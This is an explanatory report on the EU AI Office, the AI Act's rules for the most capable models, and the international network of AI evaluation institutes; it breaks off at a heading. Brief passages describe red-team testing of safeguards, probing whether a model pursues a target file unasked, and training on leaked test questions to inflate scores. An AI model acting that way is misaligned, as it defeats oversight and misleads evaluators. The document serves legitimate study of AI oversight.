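# The European Union's role in AI safety evaluation and its seat in the international network of safety institutes

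## The EU's institutions, its AI law and the safety institutes

The European Union (EU) belongs to an international network of government bodies that study and test advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The network dates from November 2024 and has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), a notice from the American standards agency, lists the other nine members as Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most members send a safety institute, a technical body that examines the most capable AI models for its government and usually has no power to regulate them. The EU is represented by the AI Office, a part of the European Commission that also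 enforces the EU's AI law against the companies whose models the network's members want to test.

### Model evaluation

Model evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards hold. For example, to learn whether a model could help a criminal break into a company's network, testers might build a mock office network of a dozen computers with realistic weaknesses and hide a file on the last machine. They give the model a way to type commands, tell it to fetch the file, and record which steps it completes, such as finding the first weakness, stealing a password or reaching the next machine. The same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so they run the test many times and report how often it succeeds.

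That rate measures capability. To test safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests), the testers switch them on and try to get the model to carry out the attack anyway. To learn about the model's tendencies, they give it only a harmless task on the same network and see whether it goes after the file unasked. Much of this testing depends on the developer. If a model runs only on the developer's own computers, only the developer can remove the safeguards, and outsiders can test the model before its public release only if the company grants them pre-release access.

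Other evaluations resemble written exams. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, worked with the American government's testing centre on a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone trying to poison people. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the company reported that roughly 30 models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best about two thirds. The models usually answered even when they had identified a possible harmful use. Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them would score well without being better at chemistry.

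### The Union, the Commission and the AI Act

The EU is a supranational body, meaning that its 27 member states have transferred some of their powers to it. It makes the rules for its internal market, the single area in which goods and services move freely, but national security remains the responsibility of each member state.

The European Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes laws, and the European Parliament, elected by citizens, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then amend and adopt them. Once a law is in force, the Commission oversees its application. In a few fields, notably competition law, it investigates and fines companies itself.

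The AI Act went through this procedure in 2024 and entered into force on 1 August, with its duties taking effect in stages. Its legal basis is the internal market, so it regulates what companies may sell and on what terms. Article 2, in the consolidated text of Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is based. The Act therefore applies to the American companies that build most of the leading models when they place those models on the Union market.

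The Act has one set of rules for AI systems and another for general-purpose models. A system is a product that people use, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications, and it runs on a trained model. The rules for systems depend on how they are used. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, describes four levels of risk. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring. Next come "high-risk" uses, such as marking exams or deciding who gets a loan, and at the bottom is a large class of systems with little or no regulation. General-purpose models have separate rules because this scheme works poorly for a model that thousands of firms will put to uses its developer never planned.

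### General-purpose models and systemic risk

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many different products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. Since "a wide range" is vague, the European Commission uses a numerical guide, which it explains in its *General FAQ*. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, FLOP for short) and it can produce text, speech, images or video. However, a model above this threshold may be too narrow to count, and one below it may be general enough.

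Some of these models also pose systemic risk, which in the AI Act is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. A model can enter this class in either of two ways:

- Its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the first figure. The law then presumes that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models.
- The Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, because its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

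The threshold is useful because a company can calculate in advance whether a model will meet it. But it is only a proxy for capability, since it measures the computation used in training, and a developer with a more efficient method may reach the same capability with less. Designation is meant to catch such models. Providers can also rebut the presumption. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it, and may argue in the notification that the model lacks the capabilities in question. The duties apply unless and until the Commission accepts that argument.

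The AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to supply documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, which cites the Commission's announcement. A provider can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 or by persuading the Commission to accept another method.

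The law already requires the companies to run their own evaluations. Most of the argument about Europe's role is about whether anyone else repeats those tests, and with what access.

### Who enforces what

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has sole authority to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so national authorities cannot open cases against model providers under these rules. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission offered cooperation and imposed no penalties. It has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

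The member states are mainly responsible for supervising AI systems. Each state has to name a market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on sale, and a notifying authority, which appoints the independent bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, market surveillance authorities can obtain documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties. The states have been slow to set them up. The deadline was 2 August 2025, but Marcelin found that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 states. The listed bodies also differ widely in kind. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, Latvia its consumer protection office and Lithuania its communications regulator.

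In 2026 the Union moved part of this work to Brussels through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Under the Act's new Article 75, set out in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office alone supervises an AI system if the same company or corporate group made both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. The office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

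The AI Office supervises both ChatGPT and the model behind it, because OpenAI makes both. If a Dutch firm builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model, the AI Office supervises the model and the Dutch authorities supervise the tool. National authorities remain responsible for several sensitive fields even when one company makes both the model and the system built on it. These exceptions include critical infrastructure, the courts, and systems that police forces, border agencies and banks provide. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU institutions' own use of AI.

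Before the amendments passed, Marcelin reported researchers' view that the Act remained mostly decentralised and that enforcement might be uneven across the Union. That concern applies to AI systems but not to the most capable models, which safety institutes study, because the law centralises enforcement for those models.

### The British institute

The United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020, took a different approach. On 2 November 2023, during the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government launched its AI Safety Institute, which its announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, presented as the first body of its kind in the world. According to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, this was the third name in a few months for one team, which had begun as the Foundation Model Taskforce and become the Frontier AI Taskforce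 before the summit.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes a body that would evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic research on AI safety, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. Its first staff were the taskforce's researchers, and the government planned to add more technical experts and secondees from industry. The case for a public body was partly that most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that built them, where outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests, such as whether a model helps with a biological weapon, also require secret knowledge that only governments hold.

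The early programme had four parts: misuse by criminals and hostile states, effects on society such as bias and persuasion, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control. In February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute and focused it more on national security and crime.

The institute's limits were equally deliberate. It was "not a regulator", and it would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions. The government defined an evaluation as a way to improve understanding, with no pass mark or conditions. The institute also had no legal right to access models. Leading companies had promised the taskforce priority access earlier in 2023, and the government said it would seek the same for the institute, but nobody had the power to fine a company that changed its mind.

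### The American institute and its conversion

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same weeks, after President Biden's executive order on AI. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that works on measurement and voluntary technical standards. It too relied on companies agreeing to cooperate, and in August 2024 it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on research and testing.

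On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. The Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, attacked the use of national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". Its role changed less than the rhetoric. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the centre would stay within NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead evaluations of risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick describing the approach at an awards ceremony a few days earlier: "we're not going to regulate it."

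The department gave CAISI, the American member of the network, one new task, which was to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This bears directly on Europe because the network's European member enforces EU rules on American companies.

CAISI continued testing under its new name. It renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the administration's priorities and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported. The new agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The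 mock break-in needs this sort of access, and CAISI got it without any power to demand it. Outsiders have little way to judge how well the arrangement works. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for such tests in August 2026 but had not published it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The name has since changed again. An executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is still part of NIST and still industry's main point of contact for testing. It is less clear how independent the centre is. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White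 House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Critics feared that the White House might soften or suppress findings, while others thought that the attention could bring the centre more money.

### Agreement and compulsion

The British and American bodies have changed their names and some of their purposes, but neither has gained the power to make a developer cooperate. Most institutes in the network also lack that power and test models by agreement. An agreement can cover a model months before release, or a version that the public will never see, but it lasts only as long as the developer finds it worthwhile.

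Developers can legally refuse to work with the British institute, but the AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand technical documents from providers that sell general-purpose models in the EU, run its own evaluations, order corrections and levy fines, including for refusing to cooperate.

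## How the EU entered the network, 2023 to 2026

The AI Office did not exist when governments first agreed to work together on testing AI models. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, spoke for the EU at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 and brought a plan for such an office. A year later the office was a founding member of the network.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

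The EU supported the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's general statement on the risks of advanced AI. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, welcomed that support when he met von der Leyen on 2 November, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2023). The EU's more specific contribution came the same day, when von der Leyen (2023), in *Remarks of President von der Leyen*, proposed four pillars for governing very complex AI systems:

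- independent scientists with public money and supercomputers to evaluate the systems
- internationally accepted procedures for testing safety
- a standard practice of reporting and following up every significant incident
- an international system of alerts from trusted observers

She took the third pillar from aviation, where investigators publish what they learn from errors, and the fourth from cybersecurity, where shared warnings keep attacks from spreading.

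Von der Leyen, the Commission's president, also argued for binding rules, and for public authorities with powers to intervene as a backstop to self-regulation. The AI Act was then in the last stage of negotiation, and the negotiators were discussing a European AI Office. She said the office would oversee the most advanced models, help to develop standards and testing practices for them, and enforce the common rules in all 27 member states. She said it should also have a "global vocation" and cooperate with similar bodies abroad, including the new British and American safety institutes, which had no law to enforce.

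The summit also held a session on safety testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of what the session agreed, the participants were ten companies and the leaders of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The governments planned to invest in their own testing capacity, exchange staff, and work towards shared methods and eventually shared standards.

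They also outlined a plan in which each government would ensure that outsiders evaluated the frontier models "developed within their countries", before and after deployment. It would then share the results, where safe, with other countries where the model was going to be used. Only one of the ten companies, Mistral of France, was based in the EU, so the American and British governments would have overseen the testing of most leading models, and the EU would mostly have received results. However, the statement preserved governments' responsibility to protect their citizens from models deployed in their territory, wherever the developer was based, which is similar to the idea behind the AI Act.

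A footnote to the statement extended the words "governments" and "countries" to cover international organisations acting within their legislative or executive powers, a provision that only the EU needed among the participants.

### The Commission sets up the AI Office

The Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December 2023. Before they formally adopted the text, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) created the office that enforces the Act. The decision took effect on 21 February "as a matter of urgency" so that preparations could begin, more than five months before the Act entered into force.

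The decision places the AI Office within the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission department for digital policy, rather than making it a separate agency. The office is subject to that department's annual management plan. Its first officials were to come from the department's existing staff, and its operating money from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology.

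The office's first listed task under the AI Act is to develop tools, methods and benchmarks for evaluating the capabilities of general-purpose models, especially very large ones with systemic risk. It must also watch for unforeseen risks, investigate possible breaches of the rules, and carry out evaluations itself. The decision requires it to work with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a technical centre within the Commission, on testing.

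Von der Leyen's phrase "global vocation" reappears in the decision's preamble, but the article on international cooperation mostly describes a regulator's work. The office is to promote the Union's approach to trustworthy AI, contribute to cooperation on regulation and governance, and help carry out international agreements. The decision does not mention safety institutes or joint testing. It requires the office to coordinate with the member states on its part in international initiatives and to keep to Union positions, obligations that a national institute reporting to a single government does not have.

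Four months later, on 29 May 2024, the Commission announced the AI Office's units and named Lucilla Sioli as its head. Sioli was the Commission's director for AI and digital industry and had been an EU official since 1997. Kroet (2024) reported in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge* that the changes would take effect on 16 June. The office was a reorganisation of an existing part of the Commission. It planned to employ 140 people, including technologists, lawyers and policy specialists, but still had to recruit about 80 of them.

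VPH Institute's *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* (2024), which reproduces the Commission's description, lists five units in the AI Office. The AI safety unit identifies the systemic risks of very capable general-purpose models, considers how to reduce them, and works on approaches to evaluation and testing. The regulation and compliance unit coordinates enforcement with the member states, contributes to investigations and administers sanctions. The other three mainly promote AI. One funds research in AI and robotics, another supports uses such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis, and the third coordinates innovation policy and investment. The office also has two advisers, one on science and one on international affairs.

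The unit most like a safety institute was therefore one of five in the AI Office, and it reported to the same head as the unit that handles sanctions. This structure has changed little. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page, which dates from May 2026 or soon after, lists a sixth unit, for health and life science, and more than 125 staff.

### The Seoul Statement

The AI Office had an American partner before the network existed. At a meeting of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council in April 2024, the two sides announced that the office and the US AI Safety Institute would work together on tools for evaluating models, according to a commentary for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The US institute signed a memorandum with its British counterpart at about the same time. Both arrangements were bilateral, so each new partner required another agreement.

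South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the next summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the leaders, meeting by video, agreed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). Its signatories were the same eleven that had joined the testing session at Bletchley, including the EU itself and three of its member states, France, Germany and Italy.

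The statement does not define a safety institute. The signatories commend work to create or expand "public and/or government-backed institutions, including AI Safety Institutes", which support safety research, carry out tests or develop guidance. A body could fit this description by doing only one of these, and the wording does not exclude regulators.

The signatories wanted their technical methods to be compatible and to complement one another. Among the steps they "may" take, they listed:

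- sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks
- monitoring harms and safety incidents
- exchanging evaluations and data sets, or creating them together
- setting up shared technical resources

The statement limits the sharing of information about models and the exchange of evaluations to what is "appropriate", and it sets no timetable for any of the steps. It mentions the network in one sentence, where the signatories express a "shared ambition" to develop one "among key partners". They did not name the partners or say how a government might become one.

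Governments described the result more firmly than the text supports. The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, a press release of the same day, presented the agreement as a commitment by ten countries and the EU to launch a network. A timeline on the Council of the EU's website credits the decision to "the EU and ten other countries", which counts the EU as a country.

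On the opening day of the summit, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* announced that the department and its institute would help to launch a scientific network, and that the institute would invite its counterparts to the San Francisco area later in the year. The network would extend the institute's existing work with the safety institutes of the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Singapore, and with "the European AI Office and its scientific components and affiliates". The American plan therefore included the AI Office eight days before the Commission announced a safety unit for it. The plan was open to safety institutes and to "other government-backed scientific offices", so bodies with other names could join.

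### From eleven signatories to ten members

The list had changed by September. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024), a release that NIST also carried on 18 September, named ten initial members. Eight states and the EU remained from the Seoul list. Kenya, which had not signed the statement, was added, while Germany and Italy were no longer included.

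The release gives no reason. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from CSIS, another American think tank, treats Germany and Italy as potential members because they had signed at Seoul. It then reports, also without explanation, that Kenya would "instead" be the final member at that stage. It is unclear whether Germany and Italy declined a place or were never offered one.

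The lack of a safety institute may have counted against Germany and Italy, but it cannot have been a strict bar, because other countries joined without a finished one. The release invited technical experts from each member's safety institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office", and Germany had not founded an institute. In March 2025, two staff members of the Kira Center, a German think tank, pressed the German government to catch up and complained that only Germany and Italy remained outside the network (Fox and Leicht, 2025, *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*). CSIS took the inclusion of Australia, France and Kenya as a sign that they might set up institutes later. France did have an evaluation programme, which its national metrology laboratory and Inria, its computer science research institute, had announced in May 2024. Kenya sent its special envoy for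 technology, Philip Thigo, to the first meeting (KBC Digital, *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*).

EU membership does not explain the omission either. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), by the AI policy research group IAPS, observed that the two countries would take part only through the EU, but the same reasoning would have excluded France.

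Kenya's place is easier to understand. It was the only African member, and the other members were all wealthy. The network said it wanted countries "at all stages of development" to share in the benefits of AI, and including Kenya was a step toward that aim. This explanation is an inference from the network's stated aims, because the announcement does not include a reason for Kenya's selection either.

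The change gave the AI Office a larger role. France was the only member state with its own seat, so the other 26, including Germany, the EU's largest economy, could take part in the network only through the office.

### San Francisco, November 2024

The members first met on 20 and 21 November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the American presidential election. TIME reported that the effect of his victory on the US institute was uncertain and that China was absent. The US institute became the network's first chair.

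In a fact sheet for the launch, the U.S. Department of Commerce published part of the joint mission statement, which calls the network "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". The members agreed on four areas of work:

- research on AI safety
- best practices for testing and evaluating models
- common approaches to matters such as interpreting the results of tests
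- global inclusion and the sharing of information

The network was a forum that did not bind its members, and they had yet to discuss its governance, structure and meeting frequency. This looseness had an advantage for the EU, because the AI Office could take part without accepting any limit on how it would later enforce the AI Act.

The meeting had three tracks: synthetic content (machine-generated images, sound and text), foundation model testing, and risk assessment. The American, British and Singaporean institutes had led a pilot testing exercise, while the AI Office was most prominent in risk assessment. The European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024) credits the AI Office and the United Kingdom with coordinating the joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced systems, which the network endorsed at the meeting.

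Under the AI Act, the AI Office had to have codes of practice ready by 2 May 2025 to guide providers of the most capable models in assessing and managing systemic risks. CSIS suggested that the office, short of time, might draw on the network's work if that work was mature enough. In San Francisco, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. The public share came from Australia, South Korea and the United States, and the office did not contribute money.

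The United States had its own reason to want the AI Office in the network. CSIS pointed out that almost all the developers subject to the Act's strictest rules on models were American. It argued that through technical cooperation with the AI Office, the United States could help shape safety norms that the EU might later apply to those companies. The following year, the Trump administration told the US institute's successor to guard against burdensome foreign regulation, and the network was useful for that purpose too.

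### Paris and Vancouver, 2025

At San Francisco, the members hoped to agree on principles for synthetic content, advance their work on risk assessment and run a broader joint test by the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The network carried out its second joint testing exercise in Paris, which the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) lists among the precursors to the third.

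The two institutes that had started the movement then dropped "safety" from their names, the British one in the same month as the Paris summit and the American one in June. The United States chaired the network, but its government now spoke of AI safety with suspicion. It could have left the network or stopped attending its meetings.

The EU attended the next directors' meeting, held in Vancouver in July alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. The Australian Department of Industry lists representatives of nine members, all except Kenya, and names Sioli in the group photograph. It lists the European participant as the European Commission, while in the Commission's own article the member is the AI Office, though the legal difference is small.

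The AI Office also had a more technical role at Vancouver than at the launch. It and two other members ran the cybersecurity tests in the third joint exercise, which covered AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision). Singapore and the United Kingdom published the findings, while Australia and Canada led a research agenda on AI-generated content. The United States, still the only chair the network had announced, led neither publication.

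### San Diego and the loss of "safety"

In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego, again alongside a research conference, this time NeurIPS. They confirmed that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became Network Coordinator.

According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December, the new name reflected the network's "evolving priorities" and a renewed focus on keeping the science of measurement and evaluation in step with the technology. The release gives no reason for dropping the word "safety". Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, linked the work to public trust, which he called the foundation of progress, and the release presented trust as a condition for people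 to adopt AI.

MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), a report from a regulatory news service, focused on that omission. The sceptical reading is that the network dropped the word because it had become a political liability, above all in Washington. The timing supports this reading. By December neither the American nor the British member still called itself a safety institute, and Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, had attacked the old agenda and would have found it awkward to support a network with "safety" in its title. But the evidence is circumstantial, since the announcement does not attribute the change to any one member.

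The official account is also plausible, because "Measurement, evaluation and science" fairly describes the members' work. They had spent much of the previous year running joint tests and learning how small differences in method change the results, and three of the four areas chosen in San Francisco already concerned research, testing or the interpretation of tests. The members probably chose the name both because it matched this work and because the American government could accept it.

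The new name describes a narrower purpose. Members can agree on how to measure a model's ability to break into computers without agreeing on how much ability is too much or what a government should do about it. That suits a group in which one member enforces binding rules and another has instructions to resist such rules abroad. The new name also drops the word "institutes", which had never described the AI Office very accurately. The office made no matching change, and its safety unit has kept its name.

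The coordinator's duties are less clear. According to the British announcement, the United Kingdom would help shape rigorous approaches to measurement around the world. Adam Beaumont, the interim director of the AI Security Institute, said that the focus would be on helping partners develop practical ways of testing advanced AI. The announcement does not explain how the members chose the coordinator, how long the role lasts or what happened to the American chair. It also gives no new position to the EU, which remained one of ten members.

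### Membership in 2026

The membership did not change when the network was renamed. NIST's 2026 notice on the network's areas of consensus lists the same ten members as the September 2024 announcement, including Kenya but not Germany or Italy.

Germany has since opened an institute, AISI Deutschland, in Berlin, as why.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) reported on 1 September 2026. The federal ministries for digital affairs and the interior set it up together after a decision by Germany's National Security Council. In a June position paper, the German digital industry association Bitkom (2026) had called for the institute to coordinate closely with its counterparts in other countries and with the AI Office, and to connect with evaluation work already under way.

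The new institute removes the most obvious practical obstacle to German membership, but Germany will not get a seat automatically, because the Seoul Statement contains no procedure for admission. If Germany joins, it will have its own seat alongside the AI Office, as France does, and Italy will be the only signatory of the Seoul Statement without one.

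## The case for the AI Office as the EU's safety institute

Some EU countries are building their own capacity to test AI models. Germany has opened an institute in Berlin, and France has its own evaluation programme. One view is that the Union needs no further body because the AI Office already is its safety institute. The office has a legal mandate to evaluate general-purpose models and a unit that works on AI safety. It can also compel a developer to cooperate, which the British and American institutes cannot.

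The European Commission's description of the AI Office supports the view that it is the EU's safety institute. So does *EU AI Office* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, which credits the office with maintaining the EU's scientific capacity for AI evaluation. Both sources describe the office's purpose but report no test results.

The AI Act is better evidence. Its provisions on models set out a process that starts with deciding which models need close supervision and can end with the Commission taking a model off the market.

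### Classifying a model

The strictest rules apply to models with systemic risk. The legal definition, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces, covers risks that are specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale through the products that companies build on those models. Such a risk must also significantly affect the Union market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission refers to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", so the set of models covered is meant to change as the technology improves.

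A general-purpose AI model is classified as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, and the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is only a presumption. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act as amended to July 2026, also allows technical tools, indicators and benchmarks to be used to show that a model has "high impact capabilities". For a model below the threshold, somebody would have to run those tests. The Commission must also change the threshold and add benchmarks when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

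One argument for the AI Office is that it needs to understand evaluation before it can know which companies fall under its strictest rules. A separate institute could run the tests and pass on the results, but the office would still need people who could judge them.

The procedure favours supervision in doubtful cases. *Article 52* requires the European Commission to reject a provider's case for exemption if the arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated". A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and for new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

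### The provider's own evaluation

Providers are responsible for the first tests. Article 55 requires them to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", as quoted in *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. They must also document their adversarial testing, and the Commission can later demand that record.

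The Code of Practice makes this general duty more specific. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to running state-of-the-art evaluations of the systemic risks they have identified. Suitable methods include practical tasks, adversarial testing and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to find behaviour that nobody predicted.

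The chapter also requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model. A signatory may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the signatory searched early for suitable evaluators and failed to appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. After release, signatories must give outside evaluators free access to the model to help monitor it.

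These promises go further than the Act, whose basic duty to evaluate does not mention outside testers. But the company chooses the evaluators and is the first to judge whether an exception applies. A public body with its own right of access can check both the tests and the choice of testers.

Under *Article 55*, a company that does not sign the Code can instead follow a harmonised European standard, and is then presumed to comply with its duties to the extent that the standard covers them. If the company does neither, the Commission has to judge its evaluation methods directly.

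### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

The AI Office has help in finding dangers from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whom the European Commission appointed for renewable terms of 24 months. Most work in universities and the rest in public bodies, independent research or civil society. Their fields include capability evaluation, cyberattacks, the security of model developers and the measurement of training computation. No more than three members may share a nationality. Members need not be EU citizens, and they include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, and Miles Brundage, an American. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland chairs the panel.

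The panel's main legal instrument is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may issue one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. In the alert, the panel must name a contact at the provider, describe the facts and give its reasons. It may also include information it gathered on its own initiative.

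At least a simple majority of the panel's members must support an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which reproduces the panel's rules. With 60 members, that means 31 votes. This requirement protects companies from the suspicions of a few experts, but it may also slow the panel down when evidence is new and disputed.

After an alert, the Commission may use its powers to assess the matter once it has informed the AI Board, the committee of member states that helps to coordinate the Act, but it is not obliged to act. Still, the panel gives the office warnings that do not depend on what developers choose to disclose. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on three subjects that a national safety institute would also study: incidents in which developers had lost control of models, people's ability to monitor models, and recursive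 self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.

### Requests for information

Once the office has a concern, its simplest tool is a request for information. Under *Article 91* of the Act, the Commission can demand the documents the Act requires a provider to draw up, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The panel can ask the Commission to send such a request when its own work requires the information.

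Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the provider must supply, the deadline and the possible fines. The office may first hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider. It sent its first requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq, and one set included questions about independent external evaluations.

In a request, the office could ask a company how many attempts a model had at each test task, how long each attempt lasted, which tools the model could use and whether the safeguards were on. An institute that relies on voluntary cooperation can ask the same questions, but it has no remedy if the answers are late or misleading.

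### The Commission's own evaluations

The power that makes the AI Office look most like a safety institute is in the European Commission's *Article 92*. After consulting the AI Board, the office may evaluate a model on either of two grounds:

- to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient
- to investigate systemic risks at Union level, "in particular" after a qualified alert

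The office can use the compliance ground only when documents do not settle the matter. The risk ground is broader because the office does not have to suspect a breach, and the words "in particular" mean that it can act without an alert. The office must consult the member states on the Board but does not need their consent. The Commission may ask for the source code and for access through an application programming interface (API, which lets one program send requests to another) or other technical means.

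The Act left the details to an implementing act, a more technical law that the European Commission adopts under powers the Act gives it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* supplied those details on 20 July 2026. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the power to fine began.

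The regulation allows much deeper access than an ordinary customer has. The Commission may ask for the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour) and for access to the computers that host it. It may also ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. Access may include every level the provider gives its own employees, and may go further. The request must be appropriate to the evaluation's aims, so the office cannot routinely demand the weights when an API would do.

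Other provisions address ways a provider could formally comply but still undermine the test. The Commission can set minimum speeds and capacities for the connection, which matters if testers need to run thousands of attempts. The provider may not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the Commission's access where necessary to protect the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider could record the test questions and train its next model to answer them.

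In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, the Future of Life Institute welcomed the draft as a source of "much-needed legal certainty" that would help the EU scrutinise models. The institute campaigns for strong oversight of AI, so its approval does not show that developers find the rules workable.

It is less clear whether the office can demand access before a model's release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported for a technology news site that the Commission could evaluate models before release, but Article 92 does not mention the timing of an evaluation. The implementing regulation partly supports the broader reading, because it lets the Commission stop a model from reaching the market in urgent cases. A provider could reply that the Act regulates models on the Union market and that an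 unreleased model is not yet there.

### Outside experts

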